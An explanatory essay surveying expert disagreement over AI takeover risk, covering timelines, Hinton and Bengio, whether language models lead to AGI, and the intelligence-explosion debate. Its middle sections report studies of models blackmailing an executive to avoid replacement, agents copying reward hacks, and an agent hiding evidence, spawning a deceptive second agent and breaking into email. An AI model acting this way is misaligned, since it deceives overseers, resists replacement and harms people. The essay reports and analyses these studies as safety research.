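An investor who ordinarily accepts 3% would need 106% if he saw a 50% chance of extinction within the year. But a 20% chance spread evenly over ten years is only about 2.2% a year, which raises the rate he needs to 5.3%. Inflation and government debt can easily move rates that much. Bond prices are therefore good evidence that investors don't expect the world to end next year, but they are poor evidence about a smaller risk that most people would still find horrifying. They also reflect only what investors believe, and investors may not have thought about the risk.

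A bet can get around the problem of worthless winnings if the optimist pays first. Cowen's colleague Bryan Caplan described one in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026). He gave Greg Colburn $250, and if the world has not ended by January 1, 2030, Colburn will pay him $500, adjusted for inflation. Leaving interest aside, Colburn should expect to come out ahead only if he thinks the chance of the world ending by then is above 50%. Someone who sincerely puts the chance at 20% should turn the bet down, so refusing it would not show that he is insincere.

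### What counts as AGI

If AGI is defined modestly, its arrival without disaster is not evidence against takeover risk. The models that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had in mind could not reliably do arithmetic, and the argument for takeover never implied that such systems could seize power. Inferring that AGI is not dangerous because it is here and nothing terrible has happened works only if "AGI" means the same thing in the premise and the conclusion. Neither Agüera y Arcas nor Cowen puts the inference that bluntly, but a modest definition makes it easy to draw.

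*Position* (2023), a paper on how to measure progress towards AGI, describes AGI as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, and mentions Agüera y Arcas and Norvig among those who make stronger claims about what then-current models had achieved. By this definition, it would have been hard to argue in 2023 that AGI had arrived. It is much easier in December 2026 if only mental tasks count, now that AI completes day-long software jobs and a mathematician working with Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis. Carlsmith's first premise instead concerns systems that can plan and have abilities that confer power, and answering questions about Burliuk falls far short of that.

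Under a stricter definition, the claim that AGI was already here in 2023 is doubtful or false, and the two men no longer have a timeline of zero. Agüera y Arcas gave no date for superintelligence in either essay. Cowen's continuum has no threshold, so it can't matter to him that nothing happened when o3 crossed one. Their reasons for doubting takeover mostly still hold, because those reasons never depended on calling current systems AGI. An AI far more capable than o3 would still need electricity and chips, and institutions would still adapt slowly.

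Years of peaceful use count for more as AI systems get closer to what Carlsmith's first premise requires. If models that could plan for days and break into well-defended networks kept doing what people asked, that would be some evidence that capable AI tends to stay under control. It would be weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a system waiting until a takeover could succeed would behave the same way.

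## Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio: shorter timelines and more alarm

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all once thought human-level AI was decades away, and all three came to expect it sooner. They saw the same chatbots appear in 2022 and 2023, but Hinton and Bengio concluded that human-level AI might take control or kill everyone, and LeCun did not. A difference in expertise can hardly explain this disagreement, since the three won the Turing Award together.

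### How far their dates moved

In March 2023 Hinton told CBS that "until quite recently" he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but that it might now take "20 years or less," as Fortune (2023) reported. Weeks later he left Google, partly to speak freely about the danger. By then he had said, in an interview quoted by TechPowerUp (2023), that he used to think machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but obviously no longer thought so.

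By April 2025, Hinton expected superintelligence in 4 to 19 years, with "a good chance" of ten or less, according to PPC Land. In mid-2026, he put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%, Fortune (2026) reported from a conference in New York. He also expected AI to surpass the best mathematicians within a decade, according to Puresource News. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reported came less than six months later, so that forecast may be much too slow. In November, Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed, according to Field (2026) in *‘Sock puppets’*.

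Bengio had thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries" away. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he revised this to "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence." His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, from the same year, gives the same range for superhuman AI, with 95% confidence, and describes his old range as 20 to 100 years. The two versions don't quite match, but he has little reason to date human-level and superhuman AI separately, because he expects a machine that learns as well as a person to become superhuman almost automatically.

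His range runs from 2028 to 2043. In late 2024, LeCun said human-level AI was "quite possibly within a decade" away, which falls within that range. Their disagreement about the danger must therefore come mostly from something other than dates.

### Copies that pool what they learn

Hinton's main reason for expecting machines to overtake people concerns hardware. He presented it in a May 2023 talk at Cambridge, summarized in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), and has repeated it since.

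A neural network stores its knowledge in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect each other. Digital hardware is exact, so engineers can run the same weights on thousands of machines, show each machine different data and then average the changes. Suppose a weight is 0.50, and one copy's data would raise it by 0.04 while another's would lower it by 0.02. The average change is +0.01, so both copies move to 0.51, and each now reflects the other's data as well as its own. In a BBC interview reported by Fortune (2023), Hinton compared this to a group of 10,000 people in which, whenever one person learns something, all the others know it at once.

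Brains can't do this because no two are wired alike, so connection strengths from one would be useless in another. People have to put what they know into words, and Bengio puts the speed of speech at 39 bits per second. At that rate, reading out a trillion 16-bit weights would take about 13,000 years. A good teacher would skip nearly all of it, but the gap is still enormous. Hinton says that digital copies share information millions of times more efficiently than people do, according to a summary of his 2025 Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture at the University of Bristol.

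Companies already use this method to train large models, and it helps explain why a chatbot knows more facts than any person. It applies less to the copies working in offices, because their weights don't normally change as they work. Kelly's complaint that LLMs don't learn from their mistakes refers to this limitation. But if somebody solves continuous learning, a lesson one working copy learns could reach all the others within hours.

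Chollet described nearly the same ability in a 2025 talk. The AI he hopes to build would keep useful pieces of programs in a shared library, so every copy could use what any one copy had worked out. He presented this as a way to speed up science and did not treat it as a cause for alarm.

Chollet's position is consistent, because pooled learning makes a system more capable without giving it any particular goal. Hinton (2023) drew the same distinction in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the summary of a talk at MIT. He suggested that digital minds might be less susceptible than people to religion and war, since they are immortal and did not evolve. But he thought that if a superintelligence ever wanted control, it was "unlikely that we could stop it," so the most urgent research question was how to make sure it never wanted control.

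Field reports that he compares people supervising such a system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult." Yet people often keep control of others who know far more than they do, as when a hospital board oversees surgeons. The board's contracts, salaries and threat of dismissal work because surgeons need money and fear losing their licenses, but nobody knows what would serve the same purpose for an AI.

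### What had kept Bengio from worrying

Bengio knew the argument for takeover risk years before it alarmed him. He read a draft of *Human Compatible*, AI researcher Stuart Russell's 2019 book about controlling advanced AI, and understood it "intellectually." But he kept believing that AI research was good for the world, "somehow looking the other way" on the risk of catastrophe.

Bengio gives several reasons for this. Human-level AI seemed very far off, and the systems in his lab were so incompetent that it was hard to feel threatened by them. He assumed that society would benefit greatly from AI long before any danger arrived. He also expected human-level AI to work quite differently from existing systems, so he saw little point in designing safety measures for it. Finally, he writes that researchers want to see themselves as doing good, and that it is painful to think one's life's work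 might be destructive.

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its mastery of language. GPT-4 then showed clear progress at deliberate reasoning, which he had spent years trying to add to neural networks. He thought this progress had probably come from more computing power and better training, without any new principle. He had also been working for two years on a method that might close the rest of the gap.

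This account explains why a shorter timeline affected him so strongly. He had already accepted, in the abstract, that a superhuman AI could escape control, but had set the problem aside mainly because it seemed distant. Once it seemed closer, he had few other reasons to stay calm. Chollet, LeCun and Kelly, by contrast, had never accepted the argument.

The psychological part of Bengio's explanation is less useful for deciding who is right. Researchers might dismiss the danger because they want to think well of their work, but alarm can also become part of someone's identity, and Bengio says he is probably still biased himself.

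### Goals that nobody intended

Bengio's central worry is that an AI system might adopt a harmful goal that nobody intended. In his May 2023 post *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, he starts from the fact that a system pursuing a goal has to work out its own subgoals. A system asked to fix climate change might design a virus that kills much of humanity, because people are the main obstacle and its instructions didn't make clear what counted as harm. Companies and armies also have reason to give their systems more autonomy, because the more autonomous ones will often beat the others.

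He compares such a system to a corporation. Society wants corporations to supply useful things without doing damage, but that is hard to measure, so it tells them to make a profit within the law. Some find loopholes, pollute and pay the fine, or lobby to change the law, and the more powerful they are, the better they are at it.

The comparison is also somewhat reassuring, since antitrust and environmental laws have curbed many corporations even though no one has solved the problem of their goals. Bengio would answer that a corporation needs people to carry out its plans, who can refuse, leak or strike, whereas an AI might not need them.

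In November, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, described a 2026 incident on stage with Hinton. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent based on Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When human maintainers got in its way, it hid the evidence and created a second agent to pose as an ordinary user and vouch for its request. Field adds that it broke into a maintainer's email. The agent apparently deceived people as a step towards finishing the task, which supports Bengio's claim that such steps can appear unprompted but doesn't show that the agent wanted lasting power.

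Bengio also argues that even a small chance of extinction deserves attention because the loss would be so large. To help people estimate the chance, Bengio suggests giving a probability to each of four statements, on the assumption that regulation stays much as it was:

- *a*: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
- *b*: if so, someone will deliberately give it a catastrophic goal.
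- *c*: if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- *d*: if *b* or *c* happens, existing defenses will protect us.

The chance of catastrophe is then roughly

*a* × [1 − (1 − *b*) × (1 − *c*)] × (1 − *d*)

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of *b* and *c* happens, if they are independent. With invented values of 50% for *a*, 20% for *b*, 30% for *c* and 80% for *d*, the result is 4.4%. Someone who becomes certain that superhuman AI will arrive within ten years should raise *a* to 100%, which doubles the result to 8.8%. But if they also think the defenses are 99% reliable, the result is only 0.44%. A change of timeline affects only *a*, so how much it alarms someone depends on their values for *b*, *c* and *d*.

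Bengio and Cowen both stress how little anyone can foresee, but they draw opposite conclusions. Cowen thinks that no particular story of doom deserves much belief. Bengio replies to this kind of argument that "uncertain" doesn't mean "unlikely," and that when a danger is broadly plausible but its details are unclear, people should work on the details. His reply is good, but it assumes that the danger is broadly plausible, which LeCun and Kelly deny.

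Bengio went on to look for a technical solution. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), he proposed a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it, and could monitor systems that do pursue goals. In September 2026, he and Hinton signed a paper on the prospect of an intelligence explosion.

### The Munk Debate

On June 22, 2023, Bengio and LeCun debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" before an audience in Toronto. Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued for the motion, and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it.

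Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The final count was 64% to 36%. The side that gains votes wins a Munk Debate, so Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a win for LeCun and Mitchell, though almost two-thirds of the voters still disagreed with them. The small shift may not reflect any change in opinion, because the voting system failed at the end and the organizers had to collect the votes by email, and it is unclear how many people answered.

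The debaters' positions are more informative than the debate's result. Von Wendt (2023) compared them point by point in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. He openly sides with Bengio and Tegmark, so their opponents might describe the positions differently.

| Question | Bengio and Tegmark | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is superintelligence possible in the foreseeable future? | Yes; Bengio says 5 to 20 years | Yes, but important elements are missing | No |
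| Would it seek power? | Yes | No, people will make it docile | No, AI has no will of its own |
| Could malicious people use AI to threaten humanity's survival? | Yes | No, the good guys will have better AI | No, it won't make existing threats much worse |

Mitchell's case rested largely on her expectation that AI would remain below human level for a long time. LeCun's case did not depend on timelines, because he granted that superintelligence was coming and argued that nobody would build an unsafe one. He compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping us out. Tegmark put the asteroid risk at one in 100 million and the AI risk above 10%.

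In the post, von Wendt also mistook a timeline estimate for a risk estimate, at first writing that Bengio put existential risk at 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the figure was for superhuman AI being built at all, and that it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

### Long timelines and strong precautions

People who doubt that AGI is close can also call for precautions, as Marcus did in 2023. In March he signed the open letter, also signed by Bengio, that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May he told a US Senate committee that AGI was not close. He also told it that companies should have to pass a safety review before releasing AI widely, much as drug companies do, and that the world needed an international AI agency.

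In October 2026 Hinton, who expects superintelligence much sooner than Marcus did then, endorsed similar measures. In an interview reported in Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he favored a review modeled on drug approval and said that people might have only a year or two left to prepare. He also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026).

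The two men worried about different things, however. Marcus argued in 2023 that mediocre, unreliable AI could do serious harm through disinformation, crime and bad advice once enough people used it. He was not worried about machines escaping control in the near term. His example shows that someone with a long timeline can want strict rules without fearing a near-term takeover.

Bengio argues for preparing for a takeover even if it is far off. He points out that people prepare for pandemics without knowing when the next one will come, and that governments are slow to adapt. If a treaty took 20 years to negotiate and bring into force, someone who expected superintelligence in 30 years would want talks to begin within ten.

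## The claim that language models do not lead to human-level AI

ChatGPT and GPT-4 alarmed Bengio because he saw them as steps toward human-level AI. Chollet and LeCun think human-level AI will come from something other than language models. If they are right, research on how today's models misbehave may not apply to human-level AI.

Chollet made the best-known statement of this view in June 2024, when he told Patel that LLMs were "more of an off-ramp on the path to AGI." He thought OpenAI had set progress toward AGI back by five to ten years, because its secrecy had led the other big labs to stop publishing their best research and the excitement over LLMs had drawn nearly everyone into the same line of work. In 2015 or 2016, he said, a thousand times fewer people worked on AI, but the field moved faster because they explored more directions.

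LeCun's version is milder. In February 2025 he told the news agency AFP that nobody would get to human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash*). On this view, LLMs could still be a step toward human-level AI, whereas calling them an off-ramp implies that they lead elsewhere. Chollet's own plans fit LeCun's version better. He told Patel that LLMs supply a memory, which would be very useful in an intelligent system, and that the hard part is building the rest. His complaint was mostly that LLMs were using up the resources needed for the rest.

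Many researchers shared at least the milder view. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a report published in March 2025. About two-thirds worked mainly at universities and a fifth were students, according to AAAI (2025). TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI.

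The question was about scaling alone, so someone who expected LLMs plus one new component to be enough could have answered "unlikely." The 76% may also be a share of fewer than 475 people, because respondents could skip topics. For example, only a little over 55% answered the questions on reasoning.

Nothing in the survey suggests that doubts about scaling made respondents relaxed about risk. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* points out that 77% put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. Russell, who contributed to the report and wrote a book on controlling advanced AI, doubts scaling and also fears losing control of AI. He criticized the "vast investments in scaling" when the report came out.

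### From doubting language models to discounting them

Skeptics can use the off-ramp claim to set aside the experiments in which LLMs lie, cheat or make threats. They seldom spell out the reasoning, but it would go like this:

1. Making LLMs bigger will not produce human-level AI.
2. Human-level AI will therefore be a different kind of system.
3. How a system misbehaves depends on what kind of system it is.
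4. The misbehavior of LLMs is therefore poor evidence about the AI that could take over.

Some people treat doubts about LLMs as a reason to dismiss the danger altogether. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who shares the doubts, criticizes this in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (Byrnes, 2023). He cites an essay by the blogger Venkatesh Rao, which concludes that a language model won't become a powerful agent but that an AI with a robot body could. Byrnes replies that people will then build AI with robot bodies sooner or later, and somebody should ask whether it will be dangerous. His other example is Sarah Constantin's post "Why I am not an AI doomer." She agrees that AGI would by default kill everyone, and disputes only that it will come soon and through bigger LLMs.

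In the more careful version, the second step does not follow from the first. If size is not enough, something has to change, but the change could be small. A commenter on Byrnes's post distinguished three claims that people often conflate. The first is that the current design will never become AGI just by getting bigger. The second is that a transformer, the type of neural network inside today's LLMs, will never become AGI by learning to predict text, though it might with other training. The third is that a transformer-based language model will never become AGI, though a language model of another design might. In each case the successor would share a lot with today's models.

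The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, compares AI methods to an evolutionary tree and asks how far back LLMs and AGI will turn out to have a common ancestor. LeCun, Chollet and Marcus all propose to build on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, rather than start from scratch. Like LLMs, LeCun's JEPA uses deep learning. Chollet wants it to guide a search for programs, and Marcus wants to combine it with something else.

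The third step is true but incomplete, because behavior also depends on a system's rewards and situation, which could be the same for an LLM and its successor. The discount should therefore be large for failures caused by learning to predict text and small for those caused by the goal, the reward or the circumstances. Two of the best-known experiments show how hard it can be to tell these causes apart.

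### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several companies. Each model played "Alex," an agent that read all of a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main version, its instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. Alex learned from the emails that the company was dropping that goal, that a model with the opposite outlook would replace it later that day, and that Kyle, the executive responsible, was having an affair.

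The researchers deliberately removed the honest alternatives to blackmail. Colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and the people next in line for Kyle's job agreed with him. Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 80%, DeepSeek's R1 79% and GPT-4o 15%. Llama 4 Maverick never did until the researchers made a small addition to the prompt, after which it did so 12% of the time.

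The researchers also tried removing the threat of replacement, the conflict over goals, or both. Either the threat or the conflict alone could lead to harmful behavior, but no model misbehaved when both were absent. Instrumental convergence would predict this pattern, since blackmail was a means to the assigned goal and to staying in operation. But the researchers had built the scenario to make blackmail look like the only option, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

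A later explanation of the result gives the skeptics some support. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded such behavior and concluded that it mostly had not. Claude 4's safety training had consisted largely of ordinary chats, so in an unfamiliar job as an email agent, the model relied on what it had learned from predicting text. It treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and many science fiction stories feature an AI that behaves badly. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude.

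An AI that had never learned from stories would not have this problem. But it might still try to remove obstacles to its goal, because any planner with a goal has a reason to do so. The versions without a threat or a conflict can't distinguish between the two explanations, because removing the conflict removes both the drama and the motive.

The explanation led to a remedy. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs that act well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. According to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has completed the original test without blackmailing anyone.

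Other failures remain. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new ones in simulated jobs and found newer models from several companies deceiving or overriding their users. They also describe a real incident in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

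*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied a more mundane failure, reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. If the test expected 2 + 2 to equal 5, for example, an agent could cheat by writing a program that returned 5 for 2 + 2 and added correctly otherwise. The agents had instructions not to do this, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified.

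Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. The experiments used six commercial models, but four-fifths of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' programs, each labeled accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

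Catching cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After an honest agent warned the team in chat, 20% still cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was already recorded as accepted.

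Vaid's two possible explanations are that the accepted label works as permission and that the cheat shows other agents a method that works. Both involve traits of LLMs, which learn from the writing of people who follow their group and readily copy examples in front of them. But any system that keeps whatever passes a bad test will end up keeping cheats, whether or not it uses LLMs. If a faulty test determined what went into the shared library of programs that Chollet hopes to build, one copy's cheat could reach all the others, much as a cheat spread through Vaid's shared record.

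The results are still far from takeover. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem, and nothing the agents did gave them power over anyone. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That could reflect better training, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did.

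### What is left after the discount

If a skeptic dismisses both experiments, the argument for takeover loses some recent evidence but none of its premises, because, as Byrnes points out, it is much older than LLMs. Even Carlsmith's higher estimate of the risk came six months before ChatGPT and three years before the blackmail study. Without the later evidence, the arguments of 2022 would remain, and a skeptic could still reject them, but not on the grounds that LLMs don't lead to human-level AI.

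If LLMs are poor evidence about the AI that matters, then the reassuring evidence from them is weak too. That includes Claude's clean record on the blackmail test, its honesty in Vaid's experiments and the years in which people have used chatbots without a catastrophe. Kelly's remark that actual harms were "almost nil" would also be about a different kind of AI. Anthropic's remedy is especially unlikely to transfer to a system that learned mainly from video and from moving a robot arm, because documents and stories change an LLM's behavior through its training on text.

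Byrnes even thinks the next kind of AI will probably be more worrying than LLMs. He expects it to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and repeats what earns a reward. An LLM is first trained to predict what people wrote, so it picks up human ways of doing things. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, including methods no person would have used or approved of. For this reason, Byrnes wrote that he would be slightly less worried if LLMs turned out to be enough to reach human-level AI.

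Byrnes has kept this view as the models have become better behaved. The interviewer in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* went back to him after noticing how capable Anthropic's programming agent had become while staying friendly and open to correction. Byrnes still expected a "qualitatively different" next generation and a ruthless superintelligence.

A reader of Byrnes's 2023 post objected that unknown methods might turn out to be easier to control than LLMs. Byrnes answered that he was comparing LLMs with systems built around reinforcement learning, not with something completely unknown. His answer depends on his guess about what comes next. LeCun has a different design in mind, which he thinks would be safer. If he is right, a change of method would be good news, but the case for that rests on the merits of his design and not on the failings of LLMs.

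### How long a new method would take

People who doubt LLMs often add that AGI must be far away, because somebody has to invent a new method first. Alexander tests this with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb for when nothing better is available. It assumes that something which has lasted *a* years has a chance of lasting at least *t* more years equal to

*a* / (*a* + *t*)

The chance falls to three-quarters when *t* is a third of *a*, and to one half when *t* = *a*. The transformer dates from 2017, so in 2026 it had gone nine years without a successor of similar importance. The rule gives a 25% chance of one within three more years and a 50% chance within nine. Alexander applies the rule to transformers and to modern deep learning. The first and last rows below apply it to two other landmarks on his list.

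| If AGI needs an advance as big as | Year | 25% chance by | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at length before answering | 2024 | 2027 | 2028 |
| The transformer | 2017 | 2029 | 2035 |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 2031 | 2042 |
| The multilayer neural network | 1967 | 2046 | 2085 |

The answer depends almost entirely on which row is right, which the rule can't determine. The rule also assumes that one advance would be enough, whereas LeCun thinks a few are still missing. But neither LeCun nor Chollet calls for an advance as fundamental as the one in the last row, since both would keep multilayer networks. For the two middle rows, the rule gives a 25% chance of the advance by about 2030, which is too high to count on it being decades away. Alexander thinks even these dates are too late, because far more people now work on AI and AI itself can help them.

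He adds that a new method would spread quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to scale up, and they now have the chips. Labs have little reason to risk money on alternatives while LLMs keep improving, but every lab will start trying them at once if LLMs stall. This agrees with Chollet that LLMs crowd out other ideas, but implies that they will stop doing so when those ideas are most needed.

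A late switch to a new method could therefore leave less time to prepare than steady progress with LLMs would. Researchers have spent years learning how LLMs fail, often on models too weak to do much damage. With a new method, they might have to start over on systems that are already powerful. Byrnes thinks the computing power behind GPT-4, or much less, would be enough for the right method, so developers might not need to spend long building larger versions.

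A reader of his post noted, however, that deep learning came from an accumulation of many small improvements. If the next method develops the same way, outsiders could see it coming, just as anyone can now follow the success rates of LeCun's robot planners. But they would have to pay attention to it while LLMs were still getting most of the money and headlines.

Byrnes and Chollet have similar doubts about language models but disagree about openness. Chollet regrets that the labs stopped publishing because it slows progress toward AGI, while Byrnes wants them to keep their most important ideas secret in order to slow it. Byrnes also suspects that a pause on training giant models, which Bengio and Marcus called for in 2023, would backfire if AGI needs a different method, because researchers would switch from building bigger models to finding better ideas.

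### Whether reasoning models are language models

The claim that bigger LLMs alone would not reach AGI has become hard to test, because the leading companies no longer rely only on size. To build their reasoning models, they train an LLM further with reinforcement learning and give it tools and ways to keep notes. Chollet and LeCun can fairly say they saw the need for something more than size.

The claim that LLMs lead away from AGI has held up less well. In 2024 Chollet told Patel that he would change his mind about LLMs if he saw a "critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the fly to something truly new. GPT-6 Astra's handling of unfamiliar games and some of the solutions to open problems in mathematics look like such cases. These systems grew out of LLMs, so LLMs now look more like a step towards AGI than a diversion from it. The mathematical results also count against a common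 view in the AAAI survey. Of those who answered the question, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and logic. The mathematical results came from neural networks, though often with a symbolic proof-checker to verify them.

In June 2026 Byrnes said he regretted writing that LLMs would "plateau." He compared them to chess programs, which get better every year and will never take over the world. He now claims that LLMs may keep improving at some things but will always be bad at others that matter. Record scores cannot disprove this claim, so it needs to specify what LLMs will remain bad at. The AAAI report's list includes long-term planning, continual learning and a memory for events, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. In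 July 2026 Wiblin still counted the gap between AI performance on tidy tasks and on messy work among the biggest open questions about AGI. The evidence he discussed included a real café and a shop where AI managers had to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

The case for discounting LLMs depends on whether a reasoning model still counts as one. If it does, the past two years of progress count against the off-ramp claim. If it is something else, as LeCun suggests, its misbehavior can't be discounted as that of an LLM. DeepSeek's R1, which blackmailed Kyle in 79% of runs, is a reasoning model, and Vaid ran GPT-5.6 Luna with its reasoning switched on. A skeptic who treats these systems as more than LLMs when they solve problems has to do the same when they cheat.

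The best reply is that these systems are hybrids, with abilities that come from the newer training and bad habits that come from the text. Kutasov and colleagues' findings fit this explanation fairly well for the blackmail. The explanation fits the faulty tests less well, because reinforcement learning can itself reward a program for passing a test it should have failed.

A takeover also might not require human-level AI, as Carlsmith's first premise allows. In a comment on his 2023 post, Byrnes wrote that he had only just begun to consider whether LLMs, despite their weaknesses, might be "powerful enough to launch a successful coup against humanity." He still thought they would not be, but he was not confident enough to discourage anyone from preparing for a coup.

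## Human-level AI without an intelligence explosion

Chollet expects AGI in about 2030, but he has argued since at least 2012 that self-improving AI will not set off an intelligence explosion. If he is right, AI would keep improving after reaching human level, but at a pace people could follow, and they might have years to notice and deal with a dangerous system. This argument doesn't depend on what language models can do, so it could hold even if he is wrong about them.

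The philosopher David Thorstad, who criticizes the idea of an intelligence explosion, describes it as a process that would quickly make AI systems orders of magnitude more intelligent than the people who built them. Progress that accelerated for a year or two and then ran out of easy improvements would fall short of this, so evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is not yet evidence of an explosion.

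### Chollet's 2017 essay

Chollet first called his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* and later softened the title to *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argues that a brain is only part of what makes someone intelligent. He doubts that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, because a human brain comes prepared for hands, a mouth and a moving head. Children who grow up without human company never properly learn to speak. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have known no writing and only one language, with fewer than 5,000 words. Chollet concludes that engineers can't make an AI ever more intelligent by improving its brain alone, just as a factory can't raise its output by speeding up only the conveyor belt.

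He also argues that no single mind improves AI. Billions of people built up the necessary mathematics, books and computers over thousands of years, and nobody could have done it alone. An AI as intelligent as a person would be no more able than a person to design its own successor. It would be one more contributor to a civilization that has long been improving its ability to solve problems without an intelligence explosion.

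Finally, Chollet points out that many things already improve themselves. Better robots can build better robots, and a bigger army can conquer territory that supports an even bigger one. He argues that none of this growth keeps accelerating, because another part of the system soon limits it. He considers science the closest comparison to a self-improving AI, and thinks it has advanced at a steady pace despite a huge increase in resources. In the interview clip *François Chollet* (AI Podcast Clips), he rejects the growing number of published papers as a measure of progress, because it mostly reflects the resources science consumes.

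He had already tried to explain this mathematically. In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) estimated that the number of scientists had grown about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, yet physics advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before. He attributed this to early researchers taking the easy discoveries. He simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and a random difficulty. Researchers arrived one at a time with 100 units of effort, and each chose the most valuable discoveries still available. On average, the first contributed 801 points of importance, the second 310 and the third 246.

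Next he imagined an AI that studies AI and uses each discovery to work faster, but each discovery is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. If the first is worth 100 points and each later one half as much as the last, the total is 100 + 50 + 25 and so on, which never reaches 200. The AI's speed depends on this total, so its speed levels off while the discoveries keep shrinking, and progress falls towards zero.

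Chollet's conclusion follows from the assumption that discoveries keep losing value by the same factor, which his simulation supports only weakly. The second researcher achieved 39% as much as the first, but the third achieved 79% as much as the second, so the decline slowed. Chollet also allowed that progress could be exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to make. His model gives no reason to think that this early phase would end before AI was far beyond human level.

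### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered Chollet in December 2017 in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. He argued that Chollet had failed to rule out an intelligence explosion, but did not try to prove that one would happen.

Chollet had claimed that general intelligence does not exist, citing a theorem that no method beats chance on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that most of those problems are pure noise, whereas the real world has patterns. He illustrated this with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After some number of flips, the rule gives the probability of heads on the next flip as

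(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

After four heads and no tails, the rule puts the chance of heads at 5/6. Someone who always guesses 73% will do slightly better if that is the coin's bias, but the rule can learn any bias. It still can't detect that a coin alternates between heads and tails, which a person would soon notice. So one method can be much more general than another even though none works on everything. People are more general than octopuses in this sense, as their trips to the Moon show.

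Chollet had also argued that if a better brain were enough to gain great power, people with exceptional IQs would already have taken over. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains have nearly the same design, so the differences between people are weak evidence about a machine that thinks a million times faster. Likewise, the fact that even the cleverest chimpanzee never built a rocket didn't show that humans never would.

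He cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence against the claim that only a civilization can make such progress. The program taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about it. Go is a poor model for most research, though, because its rules are fixed and a computer can play millions of games, each with a definite winner. AI research shares some of this advantage because researchers can measure whether a change improves a model, but doing so may take weeks and a lot of expensive chips.

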